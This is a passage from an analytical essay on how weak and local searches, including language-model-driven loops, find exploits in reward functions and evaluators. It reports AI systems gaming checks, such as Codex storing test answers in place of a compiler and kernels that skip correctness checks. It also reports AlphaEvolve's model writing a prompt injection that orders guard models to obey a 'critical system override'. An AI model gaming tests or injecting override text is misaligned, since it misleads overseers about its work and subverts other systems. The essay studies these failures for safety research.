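Researchers had tried to solve this by giving agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The best of these methods averaged about 11,500 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons these methods did no better. One is that the bonus for a place runs out as the agent revisits it. If the agent leaves a promising area to explore elsewhere, it may forget the way back, and no bonus remains along the route to guide it.

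The other reason is that agents explore by varying their actions at random, and these variations also disrupt the route to the place where new exploration would start. If a route takes 200 exact actions and each action has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced with a wrong one, the agent will complete the route with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about once in 28,500 attempts.

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the places it has reached:

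1. Pick a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
2. Return there exactly, by restoring a saved state of the emulator, much as speedrunners do.
3. Explore from there by pressing buttons at random.
4. Shrink each screen to a tiny grey picture, and treat screens with the same picture as the same place.
5. Store each new place, and replace the stored route to an old place if the new route is shorter or scores higher.

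A second stage trains a neural network to repeat the best routes reliably when the game contains some randomness. Without game-specific information, Go-Explore scored more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous record.

Go-Explore explored by pressing buttons at random, so its gain did not come from cleverer steps. An experiment in *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper by the same team, suggests that searching more widely explains only part of the gain. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only when it succeeded. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. The team then gave PPO a bonus for visiting rare places, defined in the same way as the places in Go-Explore's archive, but it still found no reward in two billion frames and never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore found successful routes to every shelf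 in 20 million frames.

Both the bonus and the archive encouraged variety, so the comparison suggests that much of the gain came from returning reliably to a promising place before exploring further. Go-Explore searches more widely than ordinary local search because it starts many short searches from places spread across the game. But it has no model of the game and doesn't plan, so in that sense it isn't a strong optimizer. It relies on restoring saved states, which is impossible outside a simulator. Another version learns to walk back to stored places instead, and it averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* when given information about the explorer's position, room and keys.

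Better exploration could prevent some exploits and uncover others. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that designers often reward intermediate steps because agents cannot find the final reward, and that these extra rewards are a common source of loopholes. A search that can find a rare reward lets the designer reward only the finished task. But the same search could presumably find exploits whose early steps earn nothing, such as the tricks speedrunners use to run their own code.

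### Crossing a valley

Evolution can sometimes get past a harmful step without an archive. In 2003, the biologist Richard Lenski, with Charles Ofria and others, published an experiment on digital organisms like those Ofria tested for copying speed. In this system, called Avida, organisms earned extra running time by performing logical operations on numbers, with larger rewards for harder operations. The hardest was to compare two numbers digit by digit and mark where they agree.

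Of 50 populations, 23 evolved this comparison operation. Lenski's team could trace every mutation in an organism's ancestry, and found that some lineages included mutations that were harmful when they appeared. In one lineage, a mutation destroyed a simpler ability, and the next mutation produced the comparison. When the team reversed the harmful mutation, the comparison disappeared.

A short calculation shows how a population can do this. Suppose a harmful mutation reduces the average number of surviving offspring from 1 to 1 − s. The mutant and all its descendants then number, on average,

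1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s

If each member of the lineage has a small chance u of acquiring the second mutation, the lineage crosses the valley with probability about u/s. With s = 0.5 and u = 1/1,000, this is 0.2 per cent, so a population that produces 500 such mutants should cross about once. If the route requires two harmful steps, each with the same s and u, one crossing takes about 250,000 mutants. A hill climber that rejects every worse copy never crosses the valley.

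The number of harmful steps in the valley therefore matters more than how harmful each one is. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the chance of crossing by less than half, whereas adding a second harmful step reduces it 500-fold. Partial credit was still essential in Avida, where none of 50 populations evolved the hardest operation when the team rewarded only that operation. The researchers wanted this operation, but the same arithmetic applies to an exploit that lies beyond a harmful step.

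### More capable agents and sudden shifts

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give the clearest evidence that weaker agents miss some exploits. They tested nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards across four tasks and compared each with a true reward that the agents never received. The tasks were directing traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, controlling a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*.

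In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged a car from a ramp onto a busy motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. For example, if the car merges and all 20 cars drive at 15 metres per second, the average speed is 15. If it stops and the other 19 drive at 20 metres per second, the average rises to 19, but the stopped car never completes its commute.

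Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and tested three other ways of making an agent more capable.

| What increased | Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All nine proxies | Generally rose | Fell for five proxies, suddenly for four of them |
| Training steps | *Riverraid* | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
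| Accuracy of observations | Epidemic | Roughly constant | Fell slightly |

Because the falls were sudden, someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen acceptable behaviour and no warning of what the larger ones would do. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

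It is less clear why the small networks missed the traffic exploit. They could probably have represented it, because stopping a car is about the simplest thing a network can do. Training probably led them to merging instead. In that case, the added size of the larger networks helped the search more than it widened the choice of policies. Pan and colleagues, however, define an agent's power by the range of policies available to it, which suggests that small networks could not represent the exploit.

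The study also shows that averages can hide individual exploits. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and earned more true reward, so Pan and colleagues counted this proxy as harmless. But some agents had found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

Size was therefore not always harmful, and four of the nine proxies caused no fall in true reward. The researchers designed these proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

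### How the anecdotes reached print

Most of the cases from evolutionary computing come from the collection that Lehman and colleagues published in 2020. They asked digital evolution mailing lists for stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors of the chosen stories became co-authors, which gave researchers a reason to send in their best ones.

The later collection by Dharna and colleagues has 26 anecdotes. The scientists involved told 16 of them for the first time, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. The editors mostly left out staged tests of whether a system would deceive or coerce people, and included some welcome discoveries, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

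Neither collection counts the experiments in which nothing odd happened, so they can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". The collections also can't show whether evolution finds more exploits than reinforcement learning, or whether exploits have become more frequent.

Editors prefer surprising stories, which makes spectacular exploits look more typical than they are. But researchers often fix a bug without reporting it, as Lehman and colleagues point out, and exploits that nobody notices also go unreported. The true rate of exploits could therefore be higher than a reader of the stories would guess.

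Dharna and colleagues also point out that the simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips resembles a six-legged robot in the 2020 collection, which flipped over and moved without its feet touching the ground. They take this resemblance as a sign that such behaviour is the rule in AI. But both results came from methods designed to collect as many different ways of moving as possible, so they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary search would find the same trick.

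A single well-documented anecdote is enough to show that a search without planning can find a given exploit, and many of the accounts explain the mechanism in enough detail to check. But the anecdotes are weak evidence about what such searches miss, because nobody can report an exploit that hasn't been found.

A few studies do report how many runs or proxies they tried, but none of their counts gives a general rate.

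| Study | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *NHL 26*, ordinary training | 20 of 20 runs ended in one of two strategies | The team does not say whether either strategy is an exploit |
| *Q\*bert*, plain evolution strategy | 1 of 3 runs found the blinking platforms | The true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent |
| Pan and colleagues | True reward fell for 5 of 9 proxies | The researchers built the faults in |

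### What a controlled study would measure

To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many exploits exist and record every run, including the failures. A study could work like this:

1. Build small simulated worlds with a known number of planted exploits. Some should give partial credit and others none, and their basins should differ in width.
2. Make the worlds small enough for exhaustive search, so that unplanned exploits also come to light.
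3. Give random sampling, hill climbing, an evolutionary algorithm, policy-gradient learning and Go-Explore the same number of trials, and repeat the comparison with several budgets.
4. Run each combination at least 100 times with different random numbers.
5. Record when each exploit first appears, and count the runs in which it never does.

The repeats matter because results in this field vary widely from run to run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports that reproducing published results is seldom straightforward. With 100 runs, a measured rate of 20 per cent would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points. If an exploit appeared in none of the 100 runs, its true rate would very probably be below 3 per cent.

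Electronic Arts had already done something similar on a small scale. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers built a level with five spots where a player would get stuck. They trained agents to move around the level and marked where each attempt timed out, and the marks revealed all five spots. These spots were not exploits, because getting stuck earns no reward, but planting them let the researchers count any that the agents missed.

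Planted exploits are limited to those that somebody thought of. To estimate how many unplanted exploits exist, researchers could apply a method that ecologists use to count animals. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ exploits and have m in common, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. For example, if each search found ten exploits and nine were the same, the estimate would be about eleven.

That estimate would probably be too low. The longer *NHL 26* experiment listed 19 strategies, though a few were near-repeats. Searches of the same kind tend to find the same easy strategies and miss the same hard ones, so their overlap makes the list look more complete than it is. Comparing an automated search with human testers would give a better estimate, if both sides published everything they found.

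## Simple search loops built around language models

A hill climber doesn't have to make its changes at random. In a newer kind of program search, a language model writes the changes, and the rest of the loop is as simple as before:

1. Show the model the current program and its score, often with notes on where the program failed.
2. Ask the model for a changed version.
3. Run the new version and let an evaluator score it.
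4. Keep the new version if it scores higher, and repeat.

Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keep a population of programs, which turns the hill climber into a small evolutionary algorithm. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and explains it as a local search among programs, with a language model supplying the mutations. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of model calls, whereas its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller models, needed millions.

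The success of a search loop depends on what proposes the changes. Suppose the score rises only when 25 bits are all correct. Random patterns succeed about once in 34 million trials. If a language model has enough information to guess the pattern once in 20 attempts, the same loop needs about 20 trials. The loop is still local and its budget is tiny, but it may not count as a weak optimizer, which also lacks planning and a model of the system it searches. A language model can supply both. An exploit found this way is therefore evidence about weak search only if a proposer with less information could also have found it.

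### Exploits that needed little knowledge

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a start-up backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system translated operations from PyTorch, a machine learning library, into CUDA kernels, which are small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, and then evolved faster versions. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to Import AI (2025), the language models Sakana tried included DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several of OpenAI's reasoning models.

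Outside users soon tested the results. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and the OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer blamed a subtle bug in Sakana's code. In an update copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana thanked a reader called main_horse for identifying the cheat. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to the statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

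A similar fault turned up in KernelBench, a set of tasks that score kernels on correctness and speed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing as a common exploit. These kernels run very fast, and they can pass the correctness check because the checker reads the output from reused memory. If the reference program has just left the correct answer there and the kernel doesn't overwrite it, the checker compares the correct answer with itself.

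Writing an empty kernel takes no knowledge of graphics processors. Random deletions like GenProg's would probably produce one quickly. Following Weimer's advice to ask whether an empty program could pass would have exposed the fault.

AlphaEvolve's exploits in geometry look similar. The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the study, wrote in a blog post, *math discovery at scale* (2025), that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's verification code. In one problem, it had to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The verifier counted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the corners in almost the same place.

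If two corners are 10⁻¹² apart, their distances from any third corner differ by at most 10⁻¹², so a verifier with a coarser tolerance treats those distances as equal. Eight corners in two tight clusters of four would pass, because the verifier would treat each corner as equally distant from the four in the opposite cluster. If the score rewards nearly equal distances, an ordinary hill climber could reach this arrangement by gradually moving the corners together, much as Punch's evolutionary algorithm piled carbon atoms on one point.

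In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried with AlphaEvolve, the score depended on integrals that the verifier estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. The team now recommends allowing only step functions with fixed step widths, because a program can integrate these exactly.

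Tao describes other fixes, such as exact arithmetic and scoring rules that assume the worst wherever a measurement is uncertain. For the "moving sofa" problem, which asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner in a corridor, the team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. If they had checked only separate moments, the sofa could have passed through a wall between one check and the next, like the simulated feet that sank into the floor between collision checks.

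Another exploit arose when Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program could pay to ask simple questions of an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. When a program asked a reasonable question, such as whether the function was periodic, the oracle sometimes repeated the whole formula in its answer. Programs that happened to trigger such leaks scored well, so selection favored them, and later versions triggered leaks faster. The team then restricted the oracle to answering "yes" or "no".

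### Exploits that random edits could hardly have written

In *RoboPhD*, Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026) compared three loops, all using Claude Opus 4.6 to write changes to a program. The simplest was their adaptation of Autoresearch, a hill climber that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It keeps a change only if the program improves on a validation set. The second loop, GEPA, keeps every program that is best on at least one validation example. The third, their own RoboPhD system, ranks programs in tournaments.

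In one task, the evolved program had to finish a computing job before a deadline. At each step it could rent a cheap machine that the provider might take back, rent an expensive one without that risk, or wait. The score was the negative of the cost in dollars, and the starting program scored −96.5. During development, the Autoresearch adaptation produced a program that read the future availability of cheap machines from the simulator's internal state and scored −85.4.

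Borthwick and colleagues call this far better than any legitimate program, although the best one in their final comparison, also from Autoresearch, scored −87.6. They redesigned the task so that programs could no longer access the simulator's internals.

GenProg only deletes, copies and swaps existing statements, so it could not have made this change unless the code for reading the simulator's state was already somewhere in the program. Typing at random would not help either, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10³⁴ strings of 20 characters, and a string with one wrong letter in a variable's name scores nothing. A language model that can open the simulator's files can copy the name from them. In the final comparison, Autoresearch could try only about 7 to 13 candidate programs within budgets of 1,500 evaluations. If the development runs were of similar length, it found the exploit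 within about a dozen proposals.

GEPA and RoboPhD never found the exploit in more than 20 preliminary runs, although they used the same language model. GEPA's model had no tools for opening files or running code, which may explain its failure. RoboPhD's model had these tools but started a new session for each program, whereas Autoresearch worked in one long session. Borthwick and colleagues suspect that unconstrained exploration within a single session makes such shortcuts easier to find. The comparison is only suggestive, because they do not say how many runs Autoresearch had, and one success in 20 runs would hardly differ from none in 20.

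Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate case in *SpecBench*, where they asked coding agents to build large programs from scratch. The agents could run a set of visible tests, and the researchers kept a second set hidden. In one task, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Instead, Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the computer and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The program it wrote recognized each visible test and printed the stored result.

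The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search loop had access only to the visible score, so it selected the table.

Each stored answer earned partial credit of about two percentage points, since there were 46 visible tests. A hill climber could have added stored answers to the real compiler one by one without losing points. But each answer had to be the right output for a particular program, which Codex could get and a random editor would have struggled to produce even once.

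The boundary between loop and proposer is also less clear than in older systems. Each step of the outer loop in SpecBench was a session, up to 20 minutes long for compilers, in which the agent could write code, run the tests and revise its work. One "proposal" could therefore contain its own search, so the number of outer-loop steps understates how much the agent tried.

### What the models wrote

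Unlike random edits, a language model's edits often come with written reasons. The clearest example is a logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve. Three doors hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, a second always lies, and a third tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asks two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

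AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would always win $110 from guards who reasoned perfectly. It averaged only $83, because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on questions about how they would answer other questions. Clearer wordings raised the average to $93 and then $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed "prompt injection", which means inserting text to override another model's instructions, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". A question claiming that there had been a system error earned $103. A longer message announcing a "critical system override" and ordering the guard to tell the truth earned the full $110.

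Some of the smaller gains may have been luck. If every wrong choice leads to one of the other two doors at random, an average of $94 over 36 trials has a standard error of about $6, so $93 and $94 are indistinguishable. The rise from $83 to $110 is much too large to be luck. The loop's scores separated good wordings from bad ones, but the idea of attacking the guards' instructions came from the language model. The interference was deliberate, because the model's output described the plan before the scores had rewarded it.

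Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, to fill an archive with every combination of skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model wrote simple scripts with comments claiming that they required skills such as tree traversal, although the code was unrelated to those skills. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

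Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying. But the first model's prompt specified which skills to target, and a model that only repeated its instructions in a comment would have produced the same text. To show that the model intended to deceive, we would need some sign that it expected the comment to influence the labels.

They also mention Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The search ended up exploiting the model that scored the answers. They argue that language models can "supercharge" old kinds of failure. The guards and stored compiler outputs support this, but the empty kernels and clustered corners look like the older exploits.

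| Case | Who wrote the changes | Trials before the exploit | Kind of step | Text describing the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg's deleted answer files | Random editor | At most about 400 programs | One small edit | None possible |
| CUDA Engineer | Several language models | Not reported | Not reported | None quoted |
| AlphaEvolve's polygon | Language model | Few, since it happened "promptly" | Small steps could suffice | None quoted |
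| AlphaEvolve's guards | Language model | Several rounds after the honest solution | A new idea, then rewording | Yes, in advance |
| Autoresearch's scheduler | Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably about a dozen programs | Large informed jump | None quoted |
| SpecBench's compiler | Codex | Later in a run that had produced a real compiler | Replacement of the whole approach | None quoted |

### Changing the model or the loop

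SpecBench comes closest to separating the effect of the coding model from that of the loop around it, because Zhao and colleagues varied both. They tried three loops: one that refines a single program step by step, one that does the same but remembers the best version so far, and a tree search that can branch from promising versions. They measured the gap between the percentages of visible and hidden tests that a program passed.

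Nearly every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. The choice of loop mattered less than the model. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three loops. Tree search gave the best hidden score with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode, another agent, so no loop was consistently safer.

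Deliberate exploits, such as the stored compiler outputs, were rare. Far more often, a program's features worked separately but failed in combination. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones because its parts did not share information. Weaker models naturally leave more of this unfinished work, which the visible tests did not detect, so the results do not show that weaker models find more exploits.

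An earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, kept the loop fixed and changed the model. Each model had 100 steps to speed up 43 graphics kernels and to improve solutions to 10 algorithm problems. The researchers counted a case as reward hacking if the visible score improved but a more realistic measure did not.

| Model | Reward hacking on kernels | Reward hacking on algorithm problems |
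|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The model with the lowest rate on kernels had the highest rate on algorithm problems, though the algorithm rates are very uncertain because there were only ten problems. The definition of reward hacking is also broad. If a kernel takes up 2 per cent of a model's training time, doubling its speed makes training only 1 per cent faster, which ordinary timing variation can hide. The kernel would then count as reward hacking even though the improvement was real.

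On the kernels, more steps widened the gap between success on the visible measure and success on the realistic one, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The team also asked the models to review their own progress for signs of cheating whenever the visible score improved, though the loop still selected programs by that score regardless of the review. Averaged over the models, this lowered the rate on kernels from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent but raised it on algorithm problems from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

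*Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write kernels with reinforcement learning, where rewards alter the model itself. A model with 7 billion parameters often copied the PyTorch reference program instead of writing a kernel. The kernels it did write seldom worked, so the copies were often the only answers that earned a reward, and training reinforced them. The researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this, but the larger model still exploited a loophole by rewriting the easy operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch. The researchers then added stricter format checks that gave such answers no reward.

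A stronger model's first success can therefore be less likely to be an exploit, even though the model is more likely to find one in a long run. Suppose that each proposal from a weak model has a 1 per cent chance of being an honest improvement and a 1 per cent chance of being an exploit. Its first success will be an exploit half the time. If a strong model has a 10 per cent chance of an honest improvement and a 2 per cent chance of an exploit, its first success will be an exploit one time in six. But honest improvements eventually run out. Over the next 100 proposals, the strong model has an 87 per cent chance of finding an exploit, compared with 63 per cent for the weak one. Short experiments could make strong models look safer than they would be in long runs.

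There is less evidence about changing the loop alone. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes repeated rewrites of the harness, the code that surrounds a language model and directs its work. A search selected the rewrites by a numerical grade. Later harnesses cheated less often on 38 kernel tests that had played no part in the selection, although selecting by grade might have been expected to encourage cheating. The study could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

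Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model inside the same AlphaEvolve loop, but they measured progress on the problem rather than exploits. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result on an easy problem, and it failed to find the most elaborate constructions on a harder one. Runs that mixed in cheap models sometimes did better than runs that used only expensive ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

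None of these experiments measures how often each combination of proposer and loop finds a known exploit. The study with planted exploits outlined earlier could do so if the exploits included an empty program that passes, a tolerance that a program can abuse by clustering points, and a variable that reveals future values. The proposers would be a random editor, a small language model, and a large language model tested with and without access to the evaluator's code. Each would run in a hill climber, in an evolutionary algorithm, and without a loop, where every proposal starts from the original program.

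The runs without a loop matter most. If the large model found the revealing variable as often without a loop as in the hill climber, selection would have contributed nothing to the discovery. If the random editor found the clustered points only inside the hill climber, the slope of the score would explain its success. The researchers would also need to save whatever the models wrote before each proposal. They would need to compare the methods at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of proposals, because a random editor can make a huge number of changes for the price of one call to a large model.

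## Does the danger lie in argmax search? The argument premise by premise

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that the worst failures of evaluation come from searching all possible plans for the one with the highest score, and that designers can avoid building agents that decide this way. Their claim is narrower than it first appears, which affects how much the cases of evolved creatures, broken tests and video game glitches count against it. Those cases look like evidence against the claim because the searches behind them compared only a tiny fraction of the candidates and still found exploits.

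### The case against argmax

Turner and Baker consider an AI system with two parts. An actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score. If the designers want diamonds, the grader might estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Any grader that people can build will overrate some plans.
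2. The space of possible plans is so large that it contains plans with enormous errors. If people do the grading, for example, some sequence of actions would impair their judgement and make them report a huge number.
3. A search of all plans for the highest score selects for those errors. This is the optimizer's curse at full strength.
4. Real agents don't have to search this way. Someone deciding how to spend a day with a brother may think of five options and choose the one that sounds the most fun.
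5. The extreme form of the problem therefore belongs to a particular design, and designers can choose a different one.

The number of options makes a large difference. If errors are heavy-tailed, so that each has about a 1/x² chance of exceeding x, the largest error is around 2 among five options and around 1,000 among a million. Someone who compares five plans will sometimes choose badly, but is unlikely to come across the worst plan that exists.

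Turner and Baker illustrate the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work. As he gets cleverer, he finds faults in her judgement and makes plans that exploit them. In the other, he cares about working hard, so he has no reason to look for such faults. Turner accepts that the second boy can still be fooled, but the boy isn't trying to find plans that would fool him.

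The argument applies to how a trained agent makes decisions and doesn't rule out using a grader during training. Rewarding an agent whenever it touches a diamond changes its network, but the agent need not end up wanting high grades. Turner and Baker explicitly allow for using a grader to train an agent that cares about diamonds. Their argument also doesn't require the actor to tamper with the grader's hardware, because a plan can exploit an error in a purely mathematical formula.

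### The opposing inference

The objection from weak optimizers has four premises:

1. Weak and local searches find exploits.
2. Some of these exploits are extreme.
3. Such exploits also exist outside toy simulators.
4. What is true of these searches is also true of a trained agent that does without argmax search.

If all four hold, giving up argmax search does not remove the problem.

Plenty of evidence shows that weak and local searches find exploits. GenProg, for example, disabled its own scoring with a single random deletion. But several of the most intricate exploits came from searches that were local but not weak. Box surfing took hundreds of millions of games to emerge, and Eurisko had a written description of the rules it was exploiting. The evidence therefore supports the claim about local searches better than the claim about weak ones.

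Whether the exploits were extreme depends on what "extreme" means. The *Q\*bert* bug multiplied the best known score by about forty, and many other exploits astonished the people who had written the rules. But Turner and Baker worry about the largest error in the whole space of plans, and none of the cases shows a local search finding that. Some searches clearly didn't find it. Two of the three *Q\*bert* runs never found the blinking platforms, and all twenty ordinary runs against the *NHL 26* goalie ended in one of the same two strategies.

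A weak search can therefore find a large error without finding the worst one. That error can still do damage, as GenProg's security holes show.

### Simulators, patches and the physical world

The third premise faces three reasonable objections. The first is that toy simulators contain unusually many bugs. Their developers trade accuracy for speed, and Taylor and Massey found weaknesses in every physics engine they tried. The rate at which creatures break such engines is therefore weak evidence of how often exploits would turn up elsewhere.

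But many of the cases involved no simulated physics. GenProg edited real programs and ran them against real test scripts. The kernels that did nothing passed a checker that researchers used to compare language models. Developers now train and evaluate AI systems with similar software, so for programming tasks, the exploits occurred in nearly the same setting as the one that matters.

The second objection is that the physical world has no integration errors. This is correct, and it rules out a whole class of exploits, including the one the twitching swimmers used.

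Scoring loopholes and measurement errors remain, because they come from the designer's rule or instrument. Bird and Layzell's radio-receiving circuit obeyed the laws of physics, but the scoring system sampled its output too briefly. Thompson's circuit, which worked on only one chip, also came from a search that had no model of electronics. Both show that a simple search can find unintended solutions in physical hardware, although only Bird and Layzell's is clearly an exploit.

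Regulations provide more examples. Householders bricked up windows and carmakers adjusted fuel-economy ratings to stay on the lower-tax side of a threshold. But they could read the rules, so these cases show that exploits exist outside simulators without showing that a weak search would find them.

Physical trials are also slower and riskier than simulated ones, so exploits that take a lot of trial and error should be rarer in physical settings, unless someone runs the search in software first and then carries out the result.

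The third objection is that researchers noticed most of the exploits and patched them. That is true of the published cases, but many of those exploits were easy to notice because they produced an absurd score or looked ridiculous on a screen. GenProg's faulty repairs did neither, and they passed as successes until Qi and colleagues checked the outputs.

Patching doesn't always solve the problem either, as Punch and Ofria both found. A weaker form of the third premise survives these objections. Bugs in simulated physics are particular to simulators, but faulty rules and faulty measurements are common wherever people measure performance.

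### Training that finds exploits and agents that look for them

The fourth premise is the weakest because it treats two different searches as one. Training searches among policies and keeps those that score well. The trained policy may or may not search when it acts.

The boat in *CoastRunners* illustrates the difference. Training found the loop in the lagoon, and the resulting network steers towards targets as they reappear. There is no evidence that the network represents the score or compares ways of raising it. If the designers stopped training and then changed the game so that only finishing the race earned points, the network would presumably keep circling. An agent that pursued points would start racing as soon as it learned of the change and would also look for loopholes in the new rule.

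Turner and Baker could therefore accept every case of a weak search finding an exploit and still keep their conclusion. Their claim is about agents that choose plans because of the grade, and the evolved creatures and circuits did not choose plans. The fourth premise does not follow from the other three.

Their conclusion doesn't cover exploits that an agent has already learned in training, however. Giving up argmax search protects against an agent that searches for new exploits, but a boat that circles because training reinforced circling still fails to finish the race.

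The two problems would overlap if training by small steps tended to produce agents that pursue reward. Turner argued in 2022 that there is no good reason to expect this by default. In policy-gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Suppose an agent gets a reward for turning right in a maze when the exit is on the right. The update favours computations that distinguish exits from walls, because those computations determined the choice. The memory location that stores the reward played no part in the choice, so the update has no obvious tendency to make the agent think about that location.

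Turner answers the objection that reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the highest-reward policy by arguing that such theorems assume the agent keeps trying everything. By the objection's logic, everyone would be certain to become a drug addict, since drugs are highly rewarding. But many people foresee what a drug would do to their desires and never take it, so the reward never changes them. An agent that influences its own training data might likewise avoid experiences that would change its aims.

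One commenter found this combination of abilities odd, because an agent that can predict how a large reward would change it can presumably also predict the reward, and a standard planning agent would then seek it. Turner replied that an agent that cares about something else could decline the reward for the same reason people avoid vices. They disagree about what the agent wants before it meets the large reward, so their exchange doesn't settle how training shapes those wants.

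Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip study, raised a more direct objection. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to do the task, because rewards never match the task perfectly. Gradient descent should therefore come to favour the reward-seeking policy. Christiano agreed that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy, but asked why it would fail at this particular step. It had, after all, produced language models that deal with the meaning of words, although one could have argued that a local method would never get beyond statistical associations.

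Turner answered that selecting for a quantity does not guarantee an agent that pursues it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people mostly pursue food, status and affection. Christiano thought the example less clear-cut, since many people do want thriving grandchildren. The two positions lead to different, testable predictions about a trained model.

### How a habit of thought spreads

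Part of the disagreement comes down to whether thinking about reward ever occurs during training, and whether it earns more when it does. Biologists have an equation for this situation. If selection copies individuals in proportion to their fitness w, the average of any trait z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness and Cov(w, z), the covariance, measures how far the trait and fitness rise together. This is the simplest form of the Price equation. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers involve reasoning about what the grader checks, and these earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others earn 0.5. If training copied answers in proportion to reward, the share would rise to 13.5 per cent after one round and pass half after seven. Nobody has to reward the reasoning itself.

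*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. One experiment used GRPO, a policy-gradient method, to train a very simple policy stored as a table. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A separate trait was correlated with that quality but did not appear in the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and these changes closely matched the equation. A trait that no action displayed could not change, however strongly it was correlated with reward.

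This result partly supports both sides. Christiano's selection argument applies once a model sometimes reasons about its grader and that reasoning raises its reward. Turner's argument requires that the model never reason this way, so that training has nothing to reinforce.

The systems in the older cases, such as the network that plays *Q\*bert*, had no concept of a score to reason about. A modern language model has read a great deal about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it probably does some reasoning about them from the start. Turner's argument is therefore stronger for the game-playing agents than for language models.

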